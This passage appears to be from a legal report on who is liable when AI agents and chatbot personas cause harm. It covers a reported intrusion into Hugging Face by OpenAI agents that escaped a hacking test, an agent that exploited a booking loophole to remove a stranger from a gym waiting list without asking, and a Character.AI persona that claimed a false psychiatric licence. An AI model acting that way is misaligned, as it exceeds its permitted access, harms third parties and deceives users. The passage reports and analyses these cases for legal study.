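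Neither lawsuit would compensate Hugging Face. Under California's unfair competition law, a private claimant can get an injunction or its own money back, but not damages. LASST is asking for an injunction. It has to show that it lost money or property itself, and it argues that the incident diverted its staff and resources. The state is seeking civil penalties and court orders. Hugging Face could presumably sue in negligence for its clean-up costs, but it does not appear to have done so. In the announcement that identified OpenAI's agents as the intruders, Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

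### Replacing or inferring intent

Legal scholars have proposed ways around the intent problem that don't require a claimant to find a guilty employee. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), start from the premise that AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. If liability depended on intention, a company could escape it by handing a task to software. They would have courts use objective standards, which don't depend on anyone's actual state of mind. A court could presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could apply a standard such as reasonable care, which doesn't require intent. The people and companies who build and use the software would be responsible.

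The underlying principle is that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI one. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would be compared to a security firm whose human testers strayed from the client's network into a stranger's. A court would have little trouble holding that firm liable. Criminal law is harder, because a presumption that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their acts could lead a court to treat a careless engineer as a deliberate hacker. Objective standards are much better suited to civil cases.

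Daniel Gervais and John Nay take nearly the opposite approach and set out factors for treating an agent's own conduct as intentional. This approach has some merit, because courts can't observe a human defendant's intent directly either and infer it from planning, persistence and concealment. An agent often leaves a fuller record of its plans than a human defendant does.

But a finding that the agent acted intentionally does not by itself make anyone liable. The law would also need a rule that attributes the agent's intention to a person or company. In the Hugging Face attack, 700 agents divided up the work, so perhaps no single agent had the whole plan, and a court would have to decide whose intention to consider.

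### Strict liability or negligence

Most of the remaining argument is about whether an operator should pay for any harm its agents do, or only for harm caused by its carelessness. Suppose better isolation for a hacking test would cost $500,000, and without it there is a 1 percent chance that agents escape and do $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, so a court that compares the cost of a precaution with the expected damage would find a lab careless for skipping the isolation. If the isolation cost $3 million, the same court would not find the lab careless. Under a rule that covers only carelessness, the victims of an escape would then bear the $100 million themselves.

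Strict liability would not make the lab buy the $3 million isolation, since paying the expected $1 million is cheaper. It would shift the loss from strangers to the lab, which affects whether the lab runs the test at all. If the test is worth $700,000 to the lab, it is worth running under negligence, where strangers bear the expected $1 million loss, but not under strict liability, where the lab bears it.

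Gabriel Weil makes the fullest case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He thinks negligence works badly for advanced AI because courts ask whether the developer failed to take a particular precaution, and nobody yet knows which precautions make such systems safe. He proposes that courts treat training and deploying the most dangerous systems as abnormally dangerous activities, a category that already includes blasting with explosives.

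Weil also proposes punitive damages for near misses. Suppose one escape in a thousand would lead to a disaster costing $1 trillion, more than any company could pay. Each escape then carries about $1 billion of expected harm that no claimant could collect, because after the disaster the company would be bankrupt or there would be no court to sue in. Weil would add a similar sum to the damages for smaller accidents, so that developers bear the cost of the risk while they can still pay. The Hugging Face intrusion, which did modest harm but revealed alarming abilities, is very close to the kind of case he has in mind.

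Weil's plan probably needs legislation, because existing American law fits both ideas poorly. The leading summary of the doctrine on abnormally dangerous activities limits it to physical harm, and stolen credentials and copied files are hard to describe that way. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court has said that they should rarely exceed nine times the ordinary damages. The figure of one in a thousand is also a guess, and a jury would have no basis for a better one.

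Bryan Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) argues instead for negligence, because it focuses on how the people who build and manage AI systems behaved, whereas strict liability and product liability focus on the technology. Under negligence, a developer that tests properly and responds to warnings should be better off than one that doesn't. IMDA's group likewise worried that strict liability treats careful and reckless developers alike. That is true of any single accident, but careful developers should have fewer accidents to pay for.

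In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI published a dated list of warnings it had missed and conceded that, in hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response. A claimant could build most of a negligence case from what it published, so the usual objection to negligence, that the victim can't see what the developer did wrong, is much weaker here. Future operators may publish less to avoid giving claimants this evidence. Strict liability would partly remove that incentive, because the case would no longer depend on whether the operator was careless.

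Strict liability seems the better rule for companies that deliberately test dangerous models, though it is much harder to justify for a man trying to get into a gym class. The companies choose the risk and profit from what they learn, while strangers like Hugging Face can do little to protect themselves.

### Who would be liable for the gym booking?

Andrew, who ran the agent, could be held responsible for the lost place on the waiting list. So could the developer, meaning the makers of OpenClaw or the company whose model the agent used.

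| Rule | Andrew | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Australian computer crime law today | Liable only if he meant the agent to change someone else's booking and knew it had no right to | Almost certainly not liable, since it knew nothing about the gym |
| Ayres and Balkin's objective standards | Answers as he would if a human assistant had removed the other customer for him | Answers if a reasonable designer would have made the agent ask first |
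| Gervais and Nay's approach | At risk, if the law also attributes the agent's intention to him | Safer, because the agent was not acting on its behalf |
| Strict liability | Liable, if the rule covers users; Weil's proposal is aimed at developers | Liable however careful it was, if the rule reaches a system this ordinary |
| Negligence | Liable if he should have seen it coming and owed the other customer a duty | Liable if it left out a sensible safeguard and owed a duty to strangers |

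The wording of Andrew's request matters most under criminal law. Someone who asks "Can you move me to the top?" doesn't necessarily want anyone removed. "Move me to the top" is an instruction, though he could still say that he expected the agent to ask the gym. It is also unclear whether the Australian offence applies, because it protects data behind an access control, and the agent had found that the system did not check who was cancelling whose booking.

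The order of events counts against Andrew on negligence. When he asked about the waiting list, the agent had already told him that it had found a way past the booking limit, so he knew that it looked for loopholes and used them. A careful person would have instructed it not to touch anybody else's booking. The developer's weak point is that the agent did something irreversible to a stranger without asking. A confirmation step before such actions would take very little work to add, but the makers of free software that anyone can modify will say that Andrew was free to add one.

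All of this is out of proportion to the other customer's loss of first place on a waiting list. Courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for a purely economic loss, and even less likely to award them for a missed workout. The gym's contract with Andrew offers a far more practical remedy, because the gym can cancel his bookings or membership without proving what he or his agent intended. No charge or lawsuit appears to have followed.

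The Philadelphia tip is a similar case with a much bigger defendant. Anthropic was identifiable and admitted what had happened, and letting a model fill in forms on random live websites was arguably careless. But the tip went to spam, so it is hard to point to any damage, and without damage there is no negligence claim, whatever the standard of care. Strict liability would make no difference either. Only a regulator with the power to fine a company for the act itself could do much about it.

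### The push in Congress

By early November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a coalition of state attorneys general had opened inquiries into the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Alabama, Montana and Florida had opened their own. Florida's attorney general had gone further on 28 September and asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology.

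Senator Josh Hawley, who is leading the Senate inquiry, had already introduced the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025. The bill would class AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design or a failure to warn. That would give the other customer at Andrew's gym a clearer way to sue the developer, if the loss were worth a lawsuit. Whether the bill would help Hugging Face is less clear, because product liability generally covers things a company supplies to others, and the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

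## Character.AI: personas made by users, a platform and a model supplier

Character Technologies released its AI to the public, unlike OpenAI, whose prototype was internal. Character Technologies' app, Character.AI, lets anyone talk with AI personas, which the company calls characters. Users have made more than 18 million of them, according to a Pennsylvania complaint summarised by Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026).

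A user writes a character's description, Character.AI runs the character, and another firm may have supplied the underlying technology. After a 14-year-old user in Florida died by suicide, his mother sued Character.AI, its founders and Google.

### The people behind the character

Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly with personas based on *Game of Thrones* characters, above all Daenerys Targaryen. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and quit basketball. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. A therapist who didn't know about the app attributed his troubles to social media. He died in February 2024, moments after telling the Daenerys persona that he would come home to it and receiving an encouraging reply.

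Four parties could have had a part in the character:

- **The writer.** Users create characters by typing in a name, a description and a definition, and can share them with others. The company also supplies characters of its own, and the court's order does not identify who wrote Daenerys.
- **Character Technologies.** The company built the model and ran the app.
- **The founders.** Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google. Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left in November 2021 to start the company.
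- **Google.** It provided cloud computing from May 2023. In August 2024 it agreed a $2.7 billion deal that gave it a licence to the company's model, and it rehired the founders.

Character Technologies was the model provider, operator and hosting platform. A user who writes a character does a small part of an operator's job by choosing the name and some of the instructions, but does not control age checks or safety filters. Garcia alleged that characters made by users still depend mainly on the company's programming and training data, and she did not sue any of the writers.

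### What the judge decided in Garcia

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). She was ruling on the pleadings, so, like the judge in Starbuck's suit against Google, she took the claimant's allegations as true. She did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused Sewell's death.

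The company argued that Character.AI was a service, so product liability did not apply. American courts have also generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and parents who sued over violent video games lost for that reason. Conway ruled that Garcia could use product liability against the app, but not against ideas or expressions as such. Garcia could therefore complain that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems and did not let users exclude indecent content.

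That distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but harder to apply to the characters' human mannerisms, which Conway also counted among the design complaints. When a character writes "Uhm", the hesitation is both a designed feature and part of the text.

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred every claim, because users have a right to receive the characters' words. Conway allowed the company to assert that right on its users' behalf, and added in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The defendants had compared characters to figures in video games without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anything.

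The case summary *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech organisation FIRE, calls Conway's analysis "cursory". The criticism is partly fair, because a reader can get ideas from a text whoever or whatever wrote it. But Conway had left the question open, and the defendants could have returned to it with better evidence.

One of Garcia's two theories against Google treated it as the maker of a component. In Florida, such a maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in fitting the component into a product and this made the product defective. Google would not have been liable under this theory merely because Character.AI built on research that Google had published for anyone to use. Garcia alleged that the model was "invented and initially built at Google" and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised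 computer chips. Conway found these allegations sufficient for the time being.

The other theory was that Google had aided and abetted the company's wrongdoing. This requires actual knowledge of the wrong, not just carelessness, and substantial help with it. Conway thought that Google's internal research into LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that it knew. She also noted that Google had tailored its services to this customer, and contrasted this with *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack by offering the Islamic State the same service it offered everyone else.

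The founders objected that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia replied that they had controlled the company so completely, and used it so improperly, that the court should not treat them as separate from it. Judge Conway gave her 90 days to look for evidence and let the founders object again afterwards. Shazeer had objected again by September 2025, according to a filing that Garcia (2025) cited in testimony to the US Senate.

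On negligence, Conway held that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control. She rejected the idea that the company had taken custody of Sewell as a hospital does of a patient. She dismissed only the claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress on his mother, partly because the conduct had not been directed at her.

### The settlement of January 2026

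In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle. Hoodline's *Pennsylvania Sues Character AI Over Chatbot Posing As Doctor* (2026) mentions the Florida settlement. Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that the company settled several suits over harm to teenagers. The parties did not publish the terms.

Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the app's design caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's approach to speech or products. Google never had to answer at trial for what its staff knew. Other judges may follow Conway's order or ignore it. When the order came out, Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggested that early wins like this one might give claimants false hope, or that their lawyers might instead "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". The settlement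 fits neither outcome very well, since a claimant who survives a motion to dismiss can get paid without a court resolving the legal questions.

### How Section 230 works

Conway did not mention Section 230, including in her description of the defendants' arguments. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) observes that parties are also fighting many of the other early chatbot cases on theories that do not depend on the statute. But an online platform would normally try a Section 230 defence first, and a company that hosts millions of characters written by users has some reason to try it.

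Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' messages because it moderated them. Services had an incentive not to moderate at all. Under the new law, courts may not treat a service "as the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". There are exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property. A defendant has to show that:

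1. it provides or uses an interactive computer service
2. the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information
3. somebody else provided that information.

Anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it, so a text can have more than one provider. Read literally, "developing" could cover almost any help a website gives its users. The Ninth Circuit narrowed the term in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), holding that a site helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com, which matched people looking for roommates, had done so by requiring users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then using the answers to decide which listings each person saw. The site kept its protection for a comments box in which users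 could write whatever they liked.

The website won anyway in 2012 because the court held that housing discrimination law did not cover the choice of a roommate. A defendant that loses Section 230 immunity must defend the rest of the case but can still win it.

A claimant can also argue that her claim has nothing to do with publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), young men died in a car crash after driving at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Two families argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let them sue because a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product does not depend on what anyone posts. Garcia makes a similar argument about the missing age check.

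The argument over where design ends and content begins continues after trial. In June 2026 Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to throw out a verdict for a young woman whose mental health its platform had harmed. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports Meta's argument that what addicted her was other people's content.

Courts are further divided over whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm showed her other people's videos of a dangerous challenge. The Third Circuit held that selecting the videos was TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 did not protect. The Ninth Circuit has generally treated recommendations as a neutral tool for passing on other people's content. In its February 2026 *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss*, Kentucky's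 Scott Circuit Court let the state sue TikTok over design features that, according to State AG Report, included its recommendations.

### Is a model's text somebody else's?

One argument for protecting generated text is that a model learned its patterns from text other people wrote and produces nothing until a user types something. On this view, it is a tool for rearranging other people's information, like a search engine assembling a snippet. A practical argument is that refusing protection would hold back online AI services. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, an article in a Harvard law journal, expects courts to refuse protection and warns of this effect. The data privacy lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep extending the statute as far as they could.

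The case against Section 230 protection is stronger. Baughman argues in *Defamation by chatbot* (2026) that a false statement which didn't exist until the chatbot produced it cannot have come from another provider. She answers the rearrangement argument with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also build sentences out of words and patterns they have met before, and remain liable for libel. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not cover generated output, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing, GZERO Media reports. Neither man's view binds a court, but the words "in part" in the statute make it hard to argue that a company had no responsibility for a sentence its own model composed.

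Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) describes two rulings by the same judge on 24 March 2026 that show the line in practice. The claimants had lost money in share scams advertised on Facebook. In *Suddeth v. Meta* they complained that Meta's algorithm had spread the advertisements, and the judge held that Section 230 barred the claim. In *Bouck v. Meta* they alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text, and the judge let the case continue. He wrote that the scammers had inspired the wording, but "that language is still the creation of Meta".

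Meta also argued that software, not a person, had screened the advertisements. The judge replied that Meta had chosen to use software and "does not now get to claim it had no idea". Goldman objects that the judge never worked out when a machine's processing amounts to its owner's knowledge. Claimants against OpenAI face the same unresolved question over the Hugging Face intrusion.

The *Bouck* claimants won a ruling in March, but in June the judge dismissed their case because, if Meta had helped write the false statements, the suit was about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred them from bringing it under state law. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the March ruling rested on unproven allegations and binds no other court. The best 2026 authority on generated text is therefore a preliminary ruling in a case the claimants lost. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a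 judge in the same district held that a platform keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate posts, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes. That is consistent with *Bouck*, since a moderating model removes other people's text without adding any.

A procedural ruling may matter more to claimants in the short run. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not make a company immune from being sued. A platform that loses a Section 230 argument early in a case can therefore no longer appeal immediately. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) and Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) both object that small services will have to pay for long lawsuits they would eventually win. The delay also gives someone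 harmed by a persona time to demand the logs that show who wrote what.

### A psychiatrist called Emilie

Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies on 1 May 2026 over Emilie, a character made by a user. The user described Emilie as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." According to the law firm Dechert, the character offered a state investigator a psychiatric assessment and claimed seven years of practice. When the investigator asked whether Emilie had a licence in Pennsylvania, the character said yes and gave a false licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie more than 45,000 times by mid-April.

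Here the description came from a user and the sentences from a model, so the Section 230 test has to go through the text piece by piece:

| Text | Who provided it | Does Section 230 protect the company? |
|---|---|---|
| The profile line calling Emilie a doctor of psychiatry | The user | Probably, as with any user's post |
| A claim to a Pennsylvania licence that the user typed into the definition, and the model repeated exactly | The user | Arguably, since the model added nothing |
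| The same claim, reworded and elaborated by the model | The user and the company | Doubtful after *Bouck* |
| A licence number the model made up | The company | Probably not |

The material contribution test supports the same conclusion. According to Pennsylvania, Emilie is unlawful because the character claims to be a licensed doctor. The user began that claim, but the model added a specific state and a license number. The company's best reply is that a user who asks for a psychiatrist should expect the model to stay in character, but that reply is weaker because the company could stop characters from inventing credentials.

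The user who wrote Emilie could also invoke Section 230, because it protects users of a service as well as its provider. She is responsible for calling Emilie a doctor, but if someone sued her over the invented licence number, she could say that the company's model supplied it. The statute would then leave her responsible for the persona she wrote and the company responsible for what its model generated. This division is sensible, although neither Congress nor the courts designed it for personas.

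The same reasoning would apply if Marla Quill were a character on such an app. If a user had given her only the personality of a neighbourhood gossip, the accusation about stolen phones would have come from the model. If the user had put the accusation in the description, the shopkeeper would do best to sue the user, whose name she would have to get from the company.

Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI under its existing Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone without a licence to hold themselves out as a doctor. The state wants a court to stop the company's characters from doing so. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* calls the suit the first enforcement action of its kind that an American governor has announced. The company replies that nobody could reasonably rely on its characters, because they are fictional and a disclaimer accompanies every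 chat.

That reply works better against a patient than against a state. A patient who sues for bad advice normally has to show that she relied on it. In *Garcia*, Conway noted that nobody had specifically alleged that Sewell believed the app's therapist characters had licences. A licensing law targets the false claim itself, whether or not a patient believed it. The harder question for Pennsylvania is whether the company held *itself* out as a doctor when it ran a character that somebody else had named and described. TechTarget reported a prediction that the company would plead Section 230. There seems to have been no ruling by early December.

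Kentucky had sued in January. According to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026), the suit relies on consumer protection and data protection laws and describes the chatbot as dangerous to children. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies* also names both founders as defendants. Dechert reports that Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee restrict AI in mental health care. The New York Senate passed a bill in May 2026 under which telling users that they are talking to a chatbot would be no defence. The final version dropped individuals' right to sue, so a patient would depend on the state's attorney general to bring a case.

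### What bankruptcy does to an injury claim

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which under US law lets a business keep running while it reorganises or sells itself. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million, which the company attributed to high development costs. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* also mentions its legal troubles.

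The filing automatically halts lawsuits for money against the company. States can usually continue cases that enforce their regulations, so Pennsylvania could still seek its injunction, but it could not collect a penalty in the ordinary way. An injured user must file a claim with the bankruptcy court by a deadline. Her claim is normally unsecured, meaning no asset backs it. Secured lenders are paid first, from the assets that back their loans. Next come the costs of the bankruptcy and certain priority debts, such as some wages and taxes. Unsecured creditors share whatever is left in proportion to what the company owes them.

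If $12 million is left for $60 million of unsecured claims, a family with a valid $5 million claim would receive $1 million. Any part of a January settlement that the company still owed would normally be an unsecured claim too. In cases with many injured people, officials can appoint a separate committee to represent them, according to Chambers' *Insolvency 2025* (2025). The committee gives them a say in the process but does not increase the money available to pay claims.

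The money for creditors comes mostly from selling the business. After an auction in early December, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to buy the platform, the brand and the AI models. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for some of its legal claims. The two sales total $44.7 million in cash, less than the reported debts. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December to decide whether to approve them.

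Even the buyer's identity took some effort to establish. The company formed to make the purchase was only a day old when Character Technologies put it forward as a bidder. Dupré reports that the judge made approval of its opening bid conditional on disclosure of its backer, which was the investment firm Octave Advisors. Forty-two state attorneys general opposed the sale, mainly over children's chat logs. Character Technologies says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

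### Whether the buyer takes on the claims

A buyer of the company's assets would probably not be liable for anything that happened before the sale. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that it would sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code permits this if certain conditions are met. The rule exists because a buyer will pay more for a business without old lawsuits attached, and the higher price goes to the creditors. An injured user therefore has a claim to a share of the sale proceeds instead of a claim against a working business.

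A buyer can agree to take on more liabilities. When General Motors sold its business in bankruptcy in 2009, the new company assumed some liabilities for deaths and injuries involving GM vehicles, as the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York recounts. The sale order otherwise protected the new company from claims against the old one, and the new company was still enforcing that protection years later, according to White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Orders Texas to Strike Allegations In State Data Privacy Suit*. Character Technologies' auction announcement does not mention injury claims.

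In 2016, however, a federal appeals court held that the General Motors order could not bar certain claims by people who had never received proper notice of the sale. That ruling could help the family of a child whose harm nobody had yet connected with the app. The new owner is also responsible for its own conduct. Users keep their characters and chat histories under the sale, so Emilie, if still available, could give a new patient a false licence number in January 2027. That patient's claim would be against the new owner, for running the character after the purchase.

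### Insurance

A company's liability insurance can survive its bankruptcy. According to the law firm Proskauer, American courts let claimants sue a reorganised company "in name only", to establish its liability and then collect from the insurer. But most policies require the company to pay the first part of a loss, which a bankrupt company may be unable to do. Insurers can also buy back their policies from the bankrupt company. Jones Day (2025) describes an asbestos case in Virginia in which insurers would do this, and a court order would then stop injured people from claiming on the policies. The money goes into a trust for the claimants, who have to accept whatever price the company negotiated.

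A compulsory insurance law could remove some of these weaknesses. It could set a minimum amount of cover, let victims sue the insurer directly, and make the insurer pay the whole loss first and recover the company's share afterwards. Motor insurance works partly this way in many countries. The insurer could also charge more for a service that let 14-year-olds in without an age check.

Insurance might be expensive. If claims and costs came to $100 million a year, that would be $5 a year for each of Character.AI's 20 million monthly users, which a subscriber paying $9.99 a month could cover. But the app is free to use, and $100 million is about three times what the platform sold for at auction. A company like this might have had to charge everyone, shut out minors or close. For victims, none of those outcomes is obviously worse than an uninsured company that operates until its money runs out,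 though adults who use the app harmlessly would disagree.

Insurers might also refuse to offer cover because they have few past claims to base a price on. If no insurer would sell the cover, a law requiring it would amount to a ban. Policies commonly exclude harm that the insured company caused on purpose, so a finding that managers knew about a danger and deliberately ignored it could help a claimant win her case but also free the insurer from paying.

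### Claims against Google

Google can afford to pay. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a Chapter 11 plan cannot wipe out claims against anyone other than the bankrupt company unless the claimants consent. An injured user who has not settled can therefore still sue Google. Proskauer warns that lawyers have tried to avoid *Purdue* by arguing that it does not cover asset sales, and the Virginia asbestos case shows that this argument can work.

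A claim against a rich supplier is worth less than it may seem, because Florida has largely abolished the rule that could make one defendant pay another's share. If a jury awarded a family $10 million and put 70 percent of the fault on Character Technologies and 30 percent on Google, Google would owe $3 million. The family would have to claim the other $7 million in the bankruptcy and would get $1.4 million of it at the 20 cents on the dollar supposed above. A jury can also assign part of the fault to someone who is not in the lawsuit, such as the user who wrote the character.

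There is still a good argument for pursuing the supplier in this case. Garcia alleged that the founders started the company to get around Google's safety rules, and that the 2024 deal returned them to Google and "le[ft] behind a shell of a company". If that is true, the people and technology moved to Google, which could pay, while the liabilities stayed with a company that could not. Character.AI was bankrupt two years after the deal. The allegation remains unproven, and Google maintained that it neither made nor distributed the app.

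Most model suppliers have a much looser connection to the personas that use their models. A provider that sells access to anybody with a credit card looks more like Twitter in *Taamneh* than like Google in *Garcia*, and it will rarely have actual knowledge of what one customer's character is doing. The component theory is a greater threat to such a provider, because the theory does not require knowledge and the model is part of the finished app. (European law approaches suppliers differently.) But product liability mainly covers physical injury and damage to property. If Marla Quill's operator had no money, the shopkeeper could not use product liability to recover her lost sales from the company that supplied the model.

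## Virtual influencers and the law on advertising endorsements

A claimant who cannot collect from a persona's operator or its model supplier might look for whoever paid for the persona's posts. Under American advertising law, a case can already start with the company whose product the persona promotes, which is usually much easier to find than the person running the account.

Lil Miquela is a well-known virtual influencer, which is a computer-generated character whose social media accounts promote products. The startup Brud launched her in 2016, and she has had deals with fashion brands, according to JD Supra's *Hey, how do we contract with a virtual influencer?*. She passed as human until 2018, when her account announced that she was a robot, as Crowell & Moring's *Does the FTC's Recent Influencer Guidance Address Robots?* recounts. If she now posted that a face cream had made her skin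 softer, the statement would be false, because she has no skin and cannot have used the cream.

### An endorser who does not exist

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), known as the Endorsement Guides, set out how the agency would treat such a post. An endorsement is a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion or experience of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser is the party whose opinion the message seems to reflect, and under the 2023 revision this party "could be or appear to be" a person, a group or an institution. In the notice announcing the revision, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the FTC explained that the new wording covers virtual influencers, writers of fake reviews and non-existent organisations. A brand therefore cannot use the endorser's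 non-existence to argue that a post was not an endorsement.

The Guides include the example of a "dog influencer", a dog with many followers online. If a manufacturer sends the owner a year's worth of dog food coupons and asks them to feature the brand in the dog's social media feed, the resulting posts are endorsements.

A virtual character can promote a product without endorsing it. If Lil Miquela only announces that a cream costs $40 and contains no perfume, she is like an unknown announcer in a television commercial, whom viewers take to be speaking for the company. InfoLawGroup's *Virtual Influencers Are Now Officially Regulated Endorsers* makes the same exception for mere spokespersons. If she says "I use it every night," she is endorsing the cream, and an endorser presented in an advertisement as a user of the product must really have used it.

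No virtual character can meet that requirement. An official at the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, said in August 2026 that a virtual persona "by its very nature cannot have used a product", according to MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026). The studio could have an employee try the cream and put the employee's words in the character's mouth, but the studio also chooses the character's complexion. It is deceptive to illustrate an endorsement with someone else's image if the image misrepresents something important about the endorser. The FTC's example is an acne treatment whose genuine testimonials appear beside stock photos of people with near-perfect skin.

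The character's post must also disclose any material connection to the seller, such as payment, free products or a family tie, if a significant minority of the audience would not expect it and it could affect how much they trust the endorsement. On social media the disclosure has to be unavoidable, so a note on the profile page is not enough. Human influencers can often say that the brand paid them, but FTC staff advise that "paid" is inadequate for an employee or co-owner. This suggests that a brand promoting its cream through a character it owns should disclose the ownership.

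Disclosing the payment does not tell consumers that the character is artificial. No FTC rule explicitly requires a brand to tell them, but according to National Law Review, the brand must do so if the omission would mislead them.

### Starting from the sponsor

Under the Guides, three kinds of party can each be liable on separate grounds:

- The advertiser, for misleading or unsupported claims made through an endorsement, and for failing to disclose its connection to the endorser.
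- The endorser, for example for claims that it knows or should know are deceptive.
- Intermediaries such as advertising agencies and review brokers, for helping to create or spread endorsements that they know or should know are deceptive, or for hiring and directing endorsers who hide the connection.

The advertiser can be liable even when the endorser is not. In one of the FTC's examples, a drug company shows a dermatologist a favourable study of its acne treatment but withholds a better study that found no benefit. The dermatologist tells followers that the treatment is clinically proven. The company is liable for that claim, but the dermatologist is not, having had no reason to doubt it.

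The FTC can therefore bring a case over Lil Miquela's post without establishing who runs her account. The post names the cream, and the company selling it can be traced because it needs some way to take customers' payments. The FTC must show that the company was behind the message, because the law does not cover an unpaid fan's post. It can demand the company's contracts, invoices and emails as evidence, and these will probably also identify the studio behind the persona. If a company reposts a stranger's praise, it becomes responsible for that praise as an advertisement, and the FTC does not need to find a payment.

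A company is still responsible for its campaign when it hires somebody else to run it. The FTC expects advertisers to instruct their endorsers, monitor what they post and deal with violations. Its staff accept that no company can know about every statement, and think they would be unlikely to bring a case over one rogue influencer if the company had a reasonable programme for doing this. If monitoring is too much work, they suggest that the company approve posts before they go out.

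A brand can easily approve two posts a week in advance. But if a language model answers comments in the character's name all day, any reply that praises the cream could be a new endorsement, and nobody can read them all beforehand. The brand could block the model from discussing what the cream does, or from promoting it in replies at all. If it did neither, it would have trouble blaming a false health claim on one rogue influencer.

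### Who can enforce the Guides

The Endorsement Guides are the FTC's non-binding interpretation of section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. In a contested case, the FTC must show that the advertisement broke the statute itself. It can obtain orders to stop a practice and sometimes refunds for consumers, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5 unless it has already sent the company formal notice that such conduct is unlawful.

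Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, so they have to rely on state consumer protection laws, many of which prohibit similar conduct and allow private lawsuits. Law360's *Gymshark's Paid Influencer 'Army' Hides Ad Deals, Says Suit* reports a proposed class action in New York that accuses the sportswear company of paying influencers who did not disclose the payments. The buyers are suing the brand, so they do not have to pursue each influencer separately.

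### The rule on fake testimonials

The FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, 16 CFR Part 465, has been binding since 21 October 2024. The FTC attached the rule's text to its *Warning Letter* (2025). A business may not write, create or sell a testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the person giving it exists, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did. A business also violates the rule if it spreads such a testimonial about its own product when it knew or should have known the testimonial was false.

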